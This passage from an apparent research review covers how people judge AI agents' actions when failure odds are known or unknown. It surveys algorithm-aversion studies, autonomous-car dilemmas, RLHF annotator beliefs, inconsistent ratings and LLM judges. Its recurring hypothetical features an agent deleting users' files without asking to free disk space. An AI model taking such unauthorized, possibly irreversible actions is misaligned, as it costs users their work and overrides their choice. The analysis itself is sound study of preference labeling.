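| Source named | Average net votes, objective questions | Average net votes, subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −0.59 | 0.94 |
| AI chatbots | −0.47 | 0.68 |
| None | −1.63 | 0.33 |

Participants showed no clear preference for either named source. On the subjective questions, where Antoniou expected aversion, economists led by 0.26 net votes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Switching one answer from incorrect to correct adds two net votes, so the lead amounts to about an eighth of an answer out of five. Within the margin of error, the economists' lead could be as large as about half an answer, and Antoniou warns that the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

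The two types of question also didn't work as the model requires. The objective questions were supposed to give participants clearer evidence of quality, but participants accurately judged only 2.3 of the five objective answers, fewer than they would have by guessing, compared with about 3.5 of the subjective answers. If aversion had appeared for only one type of question, it would have been hard to say whether beliefs or distaste caused it.

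Naming either source raised approval of the objective answers by more than one net vote. This may be because people were uncomfortable judging answers of unknown origin, but it could equally be because both labels led them to expect some competence.

Participants then rated their trust in algorithms. Among those who had judged AI answers, each step up a five-point trust scale was associated with 0.59 more net votes. An average of trust ratings for six specific tasks did not significantly predict approval, and neither did gender, age or education. Individual distrust might therefore affect ratings even when there is no average bias against AI, although people who report more trust may simply be more lenient.

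At the end, 58 of the 272 people given a source could not correctly name it, and 55 of those 58 were in the economist group. Excluding them made little difference to the results.

This task is closer to annotation than most experiments on algorithms are, because people judged AI outputs and saw no results until the end. But they could read everything they were judging, whereas a transcript may not show the harm from a deletion. Antoniou suggests that aversion may be more common when people hand a decision to an algorithm and could regret the outcome.

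### Chance, people and machines

In *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?*, Farjam (2019) let laboratory participants choose whether to depend on other people's decisions or on states generated by a computer. They preferred the computer even when both produced the same distribution of outcomes.

Betrayal aversion may explain why people trusted a machine more in the trust game, but it is an unlikely cause here. The people whose decisions mattered did not know, when deciding, that their choices could affect anyone else. Participants may have disliked depending on people, or wrongly expected worse results from them. They may also have found human decisions harder to predict, which would be a form of ambiguity aversion directed at humans. The computer only produced random outcomes, though, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a system that might perform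 well or badly.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) asked 170 students in Germany to draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student in each session would win €15 times the reported number, so students had a reason to exaggerate. The experiment varied whether a human or a machine would then carry out an audit and, to vary ambiguity, whether students knew the audit rules.

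Almost every card was a 2. A student who reported a 3 had a 10% chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The chance rose to 20% for a 4, 30% for a 5 and 40% for a 6. Reporting a 6 still had the highest average prize, €60, compared with €30 for truthfully reporting a 2.

| Auditor and rules | Honest | Exaggerated by less than the maximum | Reported a 6 dishonestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
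| Machine, disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The share of students who cheated did not differ significantly between the groups. Cheaters exaggerated more when the rules were hidden, especially with the machine auditor. Their average exaggeration rose from 2.4 with public rules to 3.7 with hidden rules for the machine, and from 2.3 to 3.1 for the human. These averages come from only 17 to 23 cheaters per group.

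Students who didn't know the rules may have had less reason to think a big lie was riskier than a small one, and a-insensitivity would add to this effect. This explanation is more likely than simple aversion to unknown odds of punishment, which should have made students more cautious when the rules were hidden.

The reason for the machine's larger effect is less clear. Most students thought humans were more error-prone and had more discretion. They may have expected a human to forgive a small lie but a machine to treat all lies alike. Protte and Mir Djawadi did not measure how likely students thought punishment was, so their results can't distinguish the effect of these beliefs from that of attitudes to ambiguity. The results do suggest that a machine with hidden rules can affect behavior differently from a machine with public ones, and that comparing humans with machines under only one of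 these conditions could be misleading.

### Explanations and accuracy figures

Developers often call a system transparent when they explain how it works, but the explanation may not show how often it fails. In the disk-space example, an annotator might learn that the agent chooses files nobody has opened for a year. An expert might infer something about the odds of failure from that rule. Learning that 50 of the agent's last 1,000 deletions removed a file someone needed would reduce ambiguity about those odds directly, because it gives the failure rate.

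The auditor experiment disclosed a mechanism that also revealed the odds, because the rules were lotteries. Explanations of AI models rarely do this.

In *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, Schmidt and Biessmann studied actual annotators and measured their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. They paid 248 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 50 movie reviews as positive or negative. One group saw only the reviews. Another also saw a model's prediction and three highlighted words that had influenced it. A third saw all of this plus the model's confidence in each prediction. The model labeled about 80% of the reviews correctly, but annotators never learned the correct labels.

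Annotators who saw predictions and highlighted words agreed with the model more often, but were no more accurate overall. When the model was wrong, they were more likely to repeat its mistake. The predictions and highlights improved accuracy on reviews where the model was confident and lowered it where the model was uncertain, even when annotators could see the model's confidence.

The prediction and the highlighted words always appeared together, so annotators may have been copying the prediction and ignoring the explanation. Stated confidence also differs from a measured failure rate, because a model can be right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

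Before labeling, each worker chose between a guaranteed $0.25 and various lotteries. Some lotteries showed the exact chance of winning, while others hid part of it. Schmidt and Biessmann classed half the workers as ambiguity averse and half as ambiguity tolerant, with no neutral category. Risk-averse workers were more likely to follow the model when they saw its predictions. Differences linked to ambiguity attitude were not statistically significant, but one of the four combinations of risk and ambiguity attitude had only 21 workers, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

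It is also unclear whether ambiguity aversion should make these annotators follow the model more or less. Someone who ignores the model has to rely on their own judgment, and they don't know how accurate that is either, so an ambiguity-averse annotator might follow the model to avoid that uncertainty.

The evidence that people respond to accuracy figures is stronger. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports a series of experiments on statistical predictions in which aversion disappeared as the AI's stated past error became smaller. Antoniou describes work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which people became more willing to rely on algorithms when given performance information, but still used them too little.

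These results can't separate the effect of more favorable beliefs from that of reduced ambiguity. A cleaner test would give people an accuracy figure that matched what they already believed, so that more favorable beliefs couldn't explain any change.

People can also become more willing to use an algorithm without any new information about it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and cared little about how much they could adjust them. Having some control also made them more likely to believe the algorithm was better than they were.

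### A chance of being exactly right

Some people avoid an algorithm because they would rather have a chance of a near-perfect answer than a better average. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports evidence of this from nine studies with 4,820 participants. Participants cared more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small error than about an equal difference between two large errors.

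Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 has a dissatisfaction score of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but a lower average score, about 1.6. The person therefore prefers the human, even knowing the odds.

A preference for variable results can look like ambiguity aversion because people avoid algorithms more when outcomes are less predictable. Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants in such settings were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this was true even of people who recognized that the algorithm was better on average, so a low opinion of its average accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Publishing the error rates would not remove this preference.

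Difficulty can have the opposite effect. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes research in which people relied more on algorithms as tasks became harder. People may doubt themselves on a hard task with a definite answer, whereas no forecaster is likely to predict an unpredictable outcome exactly.

In the disk-space example, this preference would favor the riskier action. Asking always falls 0.4 hours short of the best result, while a mistaken deletion falls 5 hours short. An annotator using the square-root rule would prefer deletion until the failure rate reached about 28%, even though the two actions save the same time on average at 8%. Such an annotator could therefore approve the deletion despite seriously distrusting the agent.

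The same preference affects how people answer questions about their beliefs. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) told participants how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and asked them to predict the number on the next flower. The average was 3.2 petals, but the most common number was 5, and 68% of participants gave a prediction within half a petal of 5. In two similar studies, people with better numerical skills were more likely to predict the most common outcome, so confusion is unlikely to explain the preference.

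An annotator's estimate of a failure rate could mislead for the same reason. Suppose the annotator thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent never fails and a 40% chance that it fails a quarter of the time. The average failure rate is 10%, so deletion is worth only 0.50 hours and the annotator prefers asking. But if a developer requests a single estimate, the annotator may answer 0%, the most likely rate. The developer would then see a cautious label from someone who seems to trust the agent completely, and could mistake ordinary pessimism for ambiguity aversion or dislike.

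### Overriding a machine and never learning

A person can also remain unsure about a machine because they keep overruling it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyzes this problem with a mathematical model of a person supervising a machine that makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. When the machine recommends a biopsy, the doctor learns whether it was right only if the biopsy is done.

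The supervisor in the model updates their belief whenever they see a result, but makes the best choice in each case and does not experiment to learn more. de Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a supervisor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever fully ignoring it. The supervisor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. These are theoretical possibilities, and the model doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

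Suppose a supervisor thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. Letting the agent delete files then saves 0.50 hours on average, so the supervisor always blocks the deletion and frees space in a safer way that saves 0.60 hours. If nobody checks whether the files mattered, the supervisor will be just as unsure after a thousand blocked deletions. Ten harmless deletions would have reduced the probability of a 20% failure rate to about 10% and raised the average saving from deletion to 0.90 hours.

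This supervisor follows Savage's theory and would accept the deletion if they had better evidence, but to an observer they seem to have a lasting aversion to unknown odds. Real ambiguity aversion would make the problem worse, because people would block more deletions and therefore see fewer results. Annotators may see no results even for the actions they approve.

### How people read a track record

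When people do see results, they learn from an AI's record much as they learn from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, ran a preregistered online experiment with 900 people and analyzed data from 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Participants saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and chose whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but some thought they were an AI's stock predictions, others a human's predictions, and others dice rolls.

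A mostly successful record raised the share of people who counted on another success by 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The difference between humans and AI was not significant in a direct comparison, but it was significant in a regression that used every individual choice. Humans and AI both differed clearly from dice.

The weak response to dice is surprising because the dice results were informative. A roll succeeded if it was above a threshold that participants didn't know but that stayed the same throughout a sequence. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance that the next roll will succeed. People may have thought of dice as pure luck and overlooked that past rolls were evidence about the threshold. They did not overlook the AI's record, which suggests that they saw it as evidence of skill.

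A good track record could therefore reduce distrust of an AI agent if annotators can see it. But eight results are weak evidence about a rare failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of completing eight runs without a mistake, so annotators who rely too heavily on a short record without failures could become overconfident.

Participants then learned how many of their own choices had been correct and chose whether an AI or a human would provide one last sequence. Among those who had seen only human predictions, 88% of the group set up to receive mostly negative feedback chose the AI, as did 75% of the group set up to receive positive feedback. Among those who had already seen AI predictions, 47% and 65% did. Participants who had not seen the AI's record were the most willing to choose it, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to AI or to its unknown odds.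 Curiosity may have played a part, and a wrong stock prediction cost them at most a small bonus.

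## How people judge what an AI does when odds are known or unknown

Annotators judge whether a machine acted well, and someone else usually bears the consequences. Most participants in experiments on algorithms instead had to decide whether to rely on a machine. Research on autonomous cars is closer to annotation, because participants say what a car should do when any choice might hurt somebody.

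### Braking or swerving

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, 872 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of an autonomous car. The car can stay in its lane and brake hard, at the risk of hitting the pedestrian, or swerve and brake, at the risk of hitting a bystander on the sidewalk. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others read that the car's systems couldn't estimate it.

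Most of the figures below come from *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis. The 66% figure comes from a less precise summary by Mobility Lab, a transportation website.

| Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Chance of hitting the bystander | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Nobody chose swerving |
| 50% | 50% | People found staying more acceptable than swerving |
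| 80% | 50% | 66% chose swerving |
| 20%, 50% or 80% | Unknown | About 70% chose staying |

Meder and colleagues report that participants' answers depended heavily on the numbers when they knew both risks, but less so when they didn't know the bystander's risk. Many also favored staying even when it did not minimize the expected harm. With an 80% risk to the pedestrian and a 50% risk to the bystander, staying would cause 30 more collisions in every 100 cases than swerving, yet about a third of participants did not choose to swerve.

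### Aversion, insensitivity or a default

Ambiguity aversion should have made people choose swerving less often when the bystander's risk was unknown, because only swerving had unknown odds. About 30% chose swerving in that condition. This figure seems to cover all three levels of risk to the pedestrian, so it should be compared with the average for the three cases with known odds, not with the 66% who chose swerving when the odds were known and the pedestrian's risk was 80%. If fewer than half of the participants chose swerving when both risks were 50%, that average was between 22% and 39%. The 30% falls within this range, so there is no clear sign that unknown odds made people less likely to choose swerving. In bets, too, people don't reliably avoid unknown odds when the outcome is a loss.

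People responded less to likelihood, which seems to fit a-insensitivity better, but they responded less to the pedestrian's odds, which were known. A-insensitivity pulls unknown odds toward fifty-fifty, so it would not change the judgment of someone who already thinks the bystander's risk is 50%.

Differences in belief could produce the same result. Suppose everyone wants the car to swerve whenever the pedestrian is in more danger than the bystander. If everyone knows that the bystander's risk is 50%, support for swerving rises from 0% when the pedestrian's risk is 20% to 100% when it is 80%. If people guess the bystander's risk, and their guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, support rises only from 20% to 80%. Each person could still be following Savage's theory exactly. The experiment didn't measure what participants believed, so it can't distinguish this from an effect of ambiguity.

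A default rule explains why people preferred staying even when both risks were 50%. Both risks were known and the expected harm was equal, so neither ambiguity aversion nor a-insensitivity can explain the preference. The press release suggests that staying fits the ordinary rules of driving, gives better control of the car and requires no information about the alternative.

This preference may exist partly because participants suspected that the stated odds left out some of the danger of swerving. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues that swerving is inherently much riskier than braking in a straight line, and that a car could rarely get the information it would need to justify swerving.

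Defaults don't always matter much. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, researchers reversed which person the car would kill if it kept going. About a quarter of participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrian in both versions, so most seem to have cared more about who died than about whether the car had to change course. The reversal had its largest effect on people in the control condition who decided deliberately. The share of them who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian fell from 38.1% to 29.1%. But all the outcomes in these dilemmas were certain, and a default may be more useful when people have to weigh probabilities.

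The best-supported of the three explanations for the preference for staying is that people treat staying as the default. In the disk-space example, asking before deleting is a similar default. An annotator who follows it may still prefer the agent that asks after learning that the failure rate is only 5%, so developers can't count on that information to change the label.

### Judging after the outcome

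In their second experiment, Meder and colleagues asked 766 people to judge the car after learning what had happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to what people thought it should have done. If the car had swerved, about 40% favored swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did when someone was.

This could be hindsight bias, but a bad outcome can also be good evidence about the failure rate. Suppose an annotator thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. After one lost file, the annotator knows the rate is 10%. The average time saved by deleting falls to 0.50 hours, so the annotator should prefer asking. One harmless deletion would only lower the estimated rate from 5% to 4.7%. Learning is a less natural explanation for the car experiment, because a collision after braking didn't change people's views at all. It could still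 fit if people thought they already knew the risk of braking.

Showing annotators the outcomes would reduce ambiguity, but it could bias their judgments if the developer mostly hears about deletions that went wrong, for example through complaints. Judgments of deletion might then fall, while judgments of asking might barely change, just as judgments of staying in lane barely changed.

### Objections that remain when the facts are fixed

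People have preferences about risk that better information would not remove. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how autonomous cars should distribute risk among road users. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not choose to minimize the probability of an accident.

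The severity of accidents can be a reason to accept a higher chance of one. A car passing between a vehicle with five people in it and a vehicle with one might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each if it stays in the middle of the gap. If it moves away from the fuller vehicle, the chances might become 0.5 in 1,000 for that vehicle and 1.8 in 1,000 for the other. The total chance of a collision rises from 2 to 2.3 in 1,000, but the expected number of people hit in the other vehicles falls from 6 to 4.3 per 1,000 trips. An annotator could likewise prefer an agent that fails more often if its failures waste a few minutes instead of destroying files. That preference would look like a mistake to a developer who compared only failure rates.

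People may also object to a machine performing an act that they would accept from a person. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, described accidents in which either the person inside a vehicle or one, two or five pedestrians had to die. In the first experiment, 187 participants judged a human driver and 173 judged an autonomous car. Both groups approved more of actions that saved more lives, but every action was rated more morally justifiable when a human had chosen it. In a second experiment, calling the car "Alina" and describing it as if it had a mind reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

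The accidents had already happened and participants knew who had died, so neither unknown odds nor a fear that the action would fail can easily explain the gap. It looks like dislike, though beliefs could still play a part, because people may think a car should have been able to avoid the accident. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed autonomous cars more than human drivers in five of six otherwise identical scenarios, with a sharp reversal in the sixth. It attributes such judgments to how capable people think the cars are.

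Researchers disagree about whether people also hold machines to a different moral standard. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants weighed the lives of pedestrians against that of one car occupant. They found it significantly more acceptable for a self-driving car to swerve when two pedestrians were at risk instead of one. For human drivers, swerving became significantly more acceptable only when three or four pedestrians were at risk, depending on whose perspective the participant took. Mayer and colleagues found some signs of such differences in their first experiment, but did not find them reliably in their second.

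Meder and colleagues also asked about human drivers. According to Mobility Lab, 75% of participants wanted a human driver to swerve when the pedestrian was in more danger, compared with 66% for the self-driving car. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% favored staying in the lane, whether a human or the car was driving. There is no sign in these figures that people judge a machine especially harshly when the odds are unknown. Similarly, researchers found that people's attitudes toward ambiguity were similar for human and machine forecasts.

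A general objection to machines matters less for preference labels than for single scores. It would affect a comparison between two AI actions only if people objected more to one than to the other, for example more to deleting files than to asking about them.

### What annotators believe the agent can do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train a system. Unlike verdicts on a past car accident, these labels change what the system does, so an annotator may need to consider whether it can carry out the behavior they reward. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied how beliefs about an agent's abilities affect labels in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

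They give the example of a car with two routes to its destination. One is short but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and safer. An annotator who sees the car complete the short route without trouble might prefer that route. But the short route is better only if the trained car can drive it reliably. A car that copies the route imperfectly, or drives badly once the recorded part ends, may go over the edge.

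Standard models of preference leave this out. One common model assumes that annotators add up the rewards they see in a recording. Another assumes that they judge each action as if the agent would behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that annotators imagine the agent continuing as they believe it will. For two recordings 1 and 2,

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(α × S₁) / [exp(α × S₁) + exp(α × S₂)]

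S = Σ γᵗ × A(s_t, a_t)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the annotator expects if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as the annotator believes it will. V(s) is the total the annotator expects if the agent behaves that way from the start, so A measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's expected behavior. S adds these differences over the recording, and γ gives later steps less weight. A larger α makes the annotator more likely to pick the recording with the higher S.

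In the disk-space example, V is the same for both actions and cancels out. If an annotator believes the failure rate is p, deletion is worth 1 − 5p hours and asking is worth 0.6 hours. If α is 10, an annotator who believes the rate is 5% will prefer asking about 18% of the time. At a believed rate of 10%, that rises to 73%.

The formula accounts for distrust, but like Bradley–Terry it has no term for ambiguity, so it would treat planning for the worst case as a pessimistic belief.

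Dandekar and colleagues then ask what annotators should believe. Assuming perfection is right for an agent that can learn perfect behavior from unlimited, error-free labels. In other cases, the ideal beliefs are the ones whose labels lead to the best agent that training can actually produce. Let J* be that agent's expected total reward and J the reward of the agent trained on the labels an annotator really gives. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

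J ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the fact that a misjudgment does harm only if it changes which action the annotator ranks highest in some situation. If it does, the two agents differ only in that situation. The annotator's error reversed the ranking, so the wrong action can be worse by at most δ. In the worst case, the agent faces that situation at every step, and the discounted losses add up to δ / (1 − γ). If the agent rarely faces it, the loss is proportionally smaller.

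Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, γ is 0.9 and the annotator values deletion as if the rate were 15%. That value is 0.25 hours instead of 0.75, so δ is 0.5 and the loss can't exceed 5 hours. The actual loss is smaller, because an agent that asks instead of deleting loses only 0.15 hours each time, or 1.5 hours in total if it faces the choice at every step. The calculation is the same whether the annotator believes the rate is 15% or is only guarding against it.

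The bound assumes that labels have no random errors and that the agent stores a separate choice for each situation. A neural network shares what it learns across situations, so an error learned in one situation could affect its behavior in others, which the bound does not cover.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation. An agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal while avoiding two cliff squares. It made a random move with a fixed probability. Simulated annotators chose between recordings based on what they believed that probability was. The table shows the trained agent's average reward.

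| Believed share of random moves | True share: 0% | True share: 10% | True share: 30% | True share: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that moved randomly 10% of the time, which did better when annotators thought it was perfect. For the agent that moved randomly 50% of the time, believing the rate was 10% led to worse results than believing it was zero, even though 10% is closer to the truth.

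Pessimistic annotators could reduce an agent's reward more than optimistic ones. Annotators who thought a perfect agent made 10% of its moves at random reduced its reward by 4.43, whereas annotators who thought the worst agent was perfect reduced its reward by 1.09. The sizes depend on this particular grid, but they show that assuming the worst isn't necessarily the safe choice when labels train an agent.

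### A crash before the questions

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their labels by showing some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car before asking for preferences. One group saw the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recordings, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same time, but in one recording it drove faster, in a way that could go badly wrong if it made a mistake. For example, the car might overtake a slow driver in one recording and wait behind in the other. Participants read that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, so they had a reason to think about what it would do next.

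Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The researchers randomly dropped eight of these to make the groups equal, leaving 46 in each. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015; effect size, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If ties are ignored, a random person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time.

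The videos also seem to have changed beliefs about the car. Participants wrote down which skills it still needed, and GPT-4 gave their answers lower safety ratings if they had seen the crash. This supports the view that beliefs affected the labels, although a vivid crash could also have made people more cautious about driving in general.

The experiment varied beliefs and did not measure attitudes to ambiguity. The control group knew least about the car, so strong ambiguity aversion might have made it the most cautious. But its caution fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. This is only weak evidence against strong aversion, because the control group's beliefs are unknown.

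Dandekar and colleagues also kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, because hesitant answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing. But an annotator who doesn't know what a car will do has good reason to hesitate, so the filter may have removed the answers most affected by ambiguity.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's known limitations, or showing them examples of its recent behavior between rounds of labeling. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by hiding failures. Neither the simulation nor the experiment tested whether such examples would produce a better agent when people supply the labels.

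### Labels that change when the question doesn't

Anyone who explains a label by the annotator's beliefs or attitudes assumes that the annotator would give the same label again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where people had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100.

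The same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions to an exchange in which a user said hello and the AI offered to help. Another gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. Another 32% were preferences that people seemed to have constructed on the spot. These shares depend on the researchers' judgment, and because they cover only inconsistent ratings, they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

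The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

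Random answers can also make annotators seem less sensitive to likelihood than they are. Suppose annotators would prefer a reliable agent's deletion 90% of the time but answer at random in 30% of cases. The observed share falls to 78%, and the reward difference calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula drops from 2.20 to 1.27. If some annotators had simply stopped reading, a developer might wrongly conclude that they cared little about reliability.

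Annotators may change an answer because they have learned more about the risk, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the original was meaningless. An annotator who watches an agent complete 20 harmless deletions may have good reason to approve the next one after rejecting the first. This explanation is less plausible when someone rates the same greeting twice, since they learn little between readings. A developer who filtered out annotators for changing their minds could remove the people who were learning the failure rate.

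### Language models as judges

Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers increasingly use language models instead of people to evaluate AI outputs, so a model that avoided unknown odds could affect many labels. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families Ellsberg's choice between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing red from either won the same prize.

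Most of the models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. One version of Olmo appeared neutral because its choices mostly followed the order of the options. When the odds were known, the smallest Qwen3 model chose almost exactly as someone maximizing average winnings would, so its preference for the known urn didn't come from a general caution about gambles.

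A nearly unanimous choice doesn't prove a strong preference, though. People with a slight aversion still pick the unknown bet fairly often because they make errors, but a model that made no errors would pick the known urn every time, however slight its aversion. To measure the strength of the aversion, researchers would have to lower the known odds until the model switched. Red was also the winning color in every case, so a model could have chosen the known urn because it expected few red balls in the unknown one.

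If the judge is this consistent, even a slight aversion could give the reward model a very strong preference for the known option. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99–1 split becomes a reward difference of 4.60, compared with 0.58 for the split that a typical person's aversion might produce.

Tak and colleagues tested how models choose between urns, not how they judge another AI's behavior. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems, which may respond differently. A model that avoids an urn with unknown odds may not penalize an unauthorized deletion, or may do so for a different reason.

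### What nobody has measured in these annotators

None of these studies measured the ambiguity attitudes of people comparing AI actions to train a reward model. Schmidt and Biessmann came closest by testing paid annotators with lotteries, but those annotators were labeling movie reviews with an AI's help. Developers may have unpublished measurements, but without them it is unknown how many annotators are ambiguity averse when they judge an agent, how strong the aversion is, and how often it changes a label.

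Existing datasets may not fill this gap. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress and working conditions can shift annotators' preferences, though they have not yet tested this. They point out that the available data usually contain the prompt, the responses and the label, but not what the annotator had seen before or how long they had been working. Without a record of earlier transcripts, a researcher can't tell how much an annotator had learned about an agent's failure rate. The data don't always identify annotators either, so a developer who measured annotators' attitudes now might be unable to match the results to their earlier labels.

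## What a reward model can infer from preference labels

Better records of what annotators had seen would make their labels easier to interpret, but part of the problem is mathematical. If every label concerns an agent with the same unknown failure rate, no number of labels can show whether annotators expect the agent to fail, think a failure would be very bad, or dislike not knowing the odds.

### One value, several explanations

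In the disk-space example, let L be the hours lost when the agent deletes a file someone needed, and let q be the failure rate that the annotator acts on. Deletion is then worth

V = (1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L)

An annotator who follows Savage's theory acts on the rate they believe, while a maxmin annotator acts on the highest rate they consider possible. So q already combines a belief with an attitude to ambiguity, and V combines both with the cost of failure. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they depend on all three only through V:

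P(asking preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[0.6 − V]))

Here 0.6 is the value of asking first, and β measures how consistently the annotator picks the action they value more. With β = 10 and V = 0.25, the annotator prefers asking in about 97% of comparisons. With unlimited labels, a developer could learn this percentage exactly, and could also work out that V is 0.25 if they already knew β from comparisons between actions whose results are certain. But they couldn't determine q and L separately from the labels, because every combination in which q(1 + L) equals 0.75 gives the same V.

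| Explanation | Average rate believed | Rate acted on | Cost of a lost file | Value of deletion | Value once the rate is known to be 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 15% | 15% | 4 hours | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 5% | 15% | 4 hours | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| High cost of failure | 5% | 5% | 14 hours | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Some aversion, fairly high cost | 5% | 10% | 6.5 hours | 0.25 | 0.63 |

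All four annotators give the same labels now, but if they learned the true rate, three would prefer deletion and one would still prefer asking. An objection to unauthorized deletion can also produce the value of 0.25, as the earlier table of readings shows.

Comparisons that vary how many hours a failure wastes would narrow the possibilities. If annotators judged file deletions knowing that losing the files would waste 2, 4 or 8 hours, each extra hour would lower V by q, so the developer could infer that q is 15%. The developer still couldn't tell whether 15% was the annotator's honest estimate or the top of a wide range without other information, such as answers to new questions.

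### Why more behavior is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this result. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. It models a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a "planner," which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

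For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the reward function is. An annotator who always prefers asking might therefore want nothing and choose by habit, value asking for its own sake and choose perfectly, or hate asking and always pick the action they like least. Watching the annotator for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the annotator would do in every situation.

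When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, the three odd explanations are about as short as an explanation of the behavior can be. They argue that a realistic account has to be longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it appears, but they can't prove this because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of nearly the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite.

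Developers therefore need assumptions, which they can't infer from behavior, about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula is one, because it treats every choice of the lower-reward option as random error.

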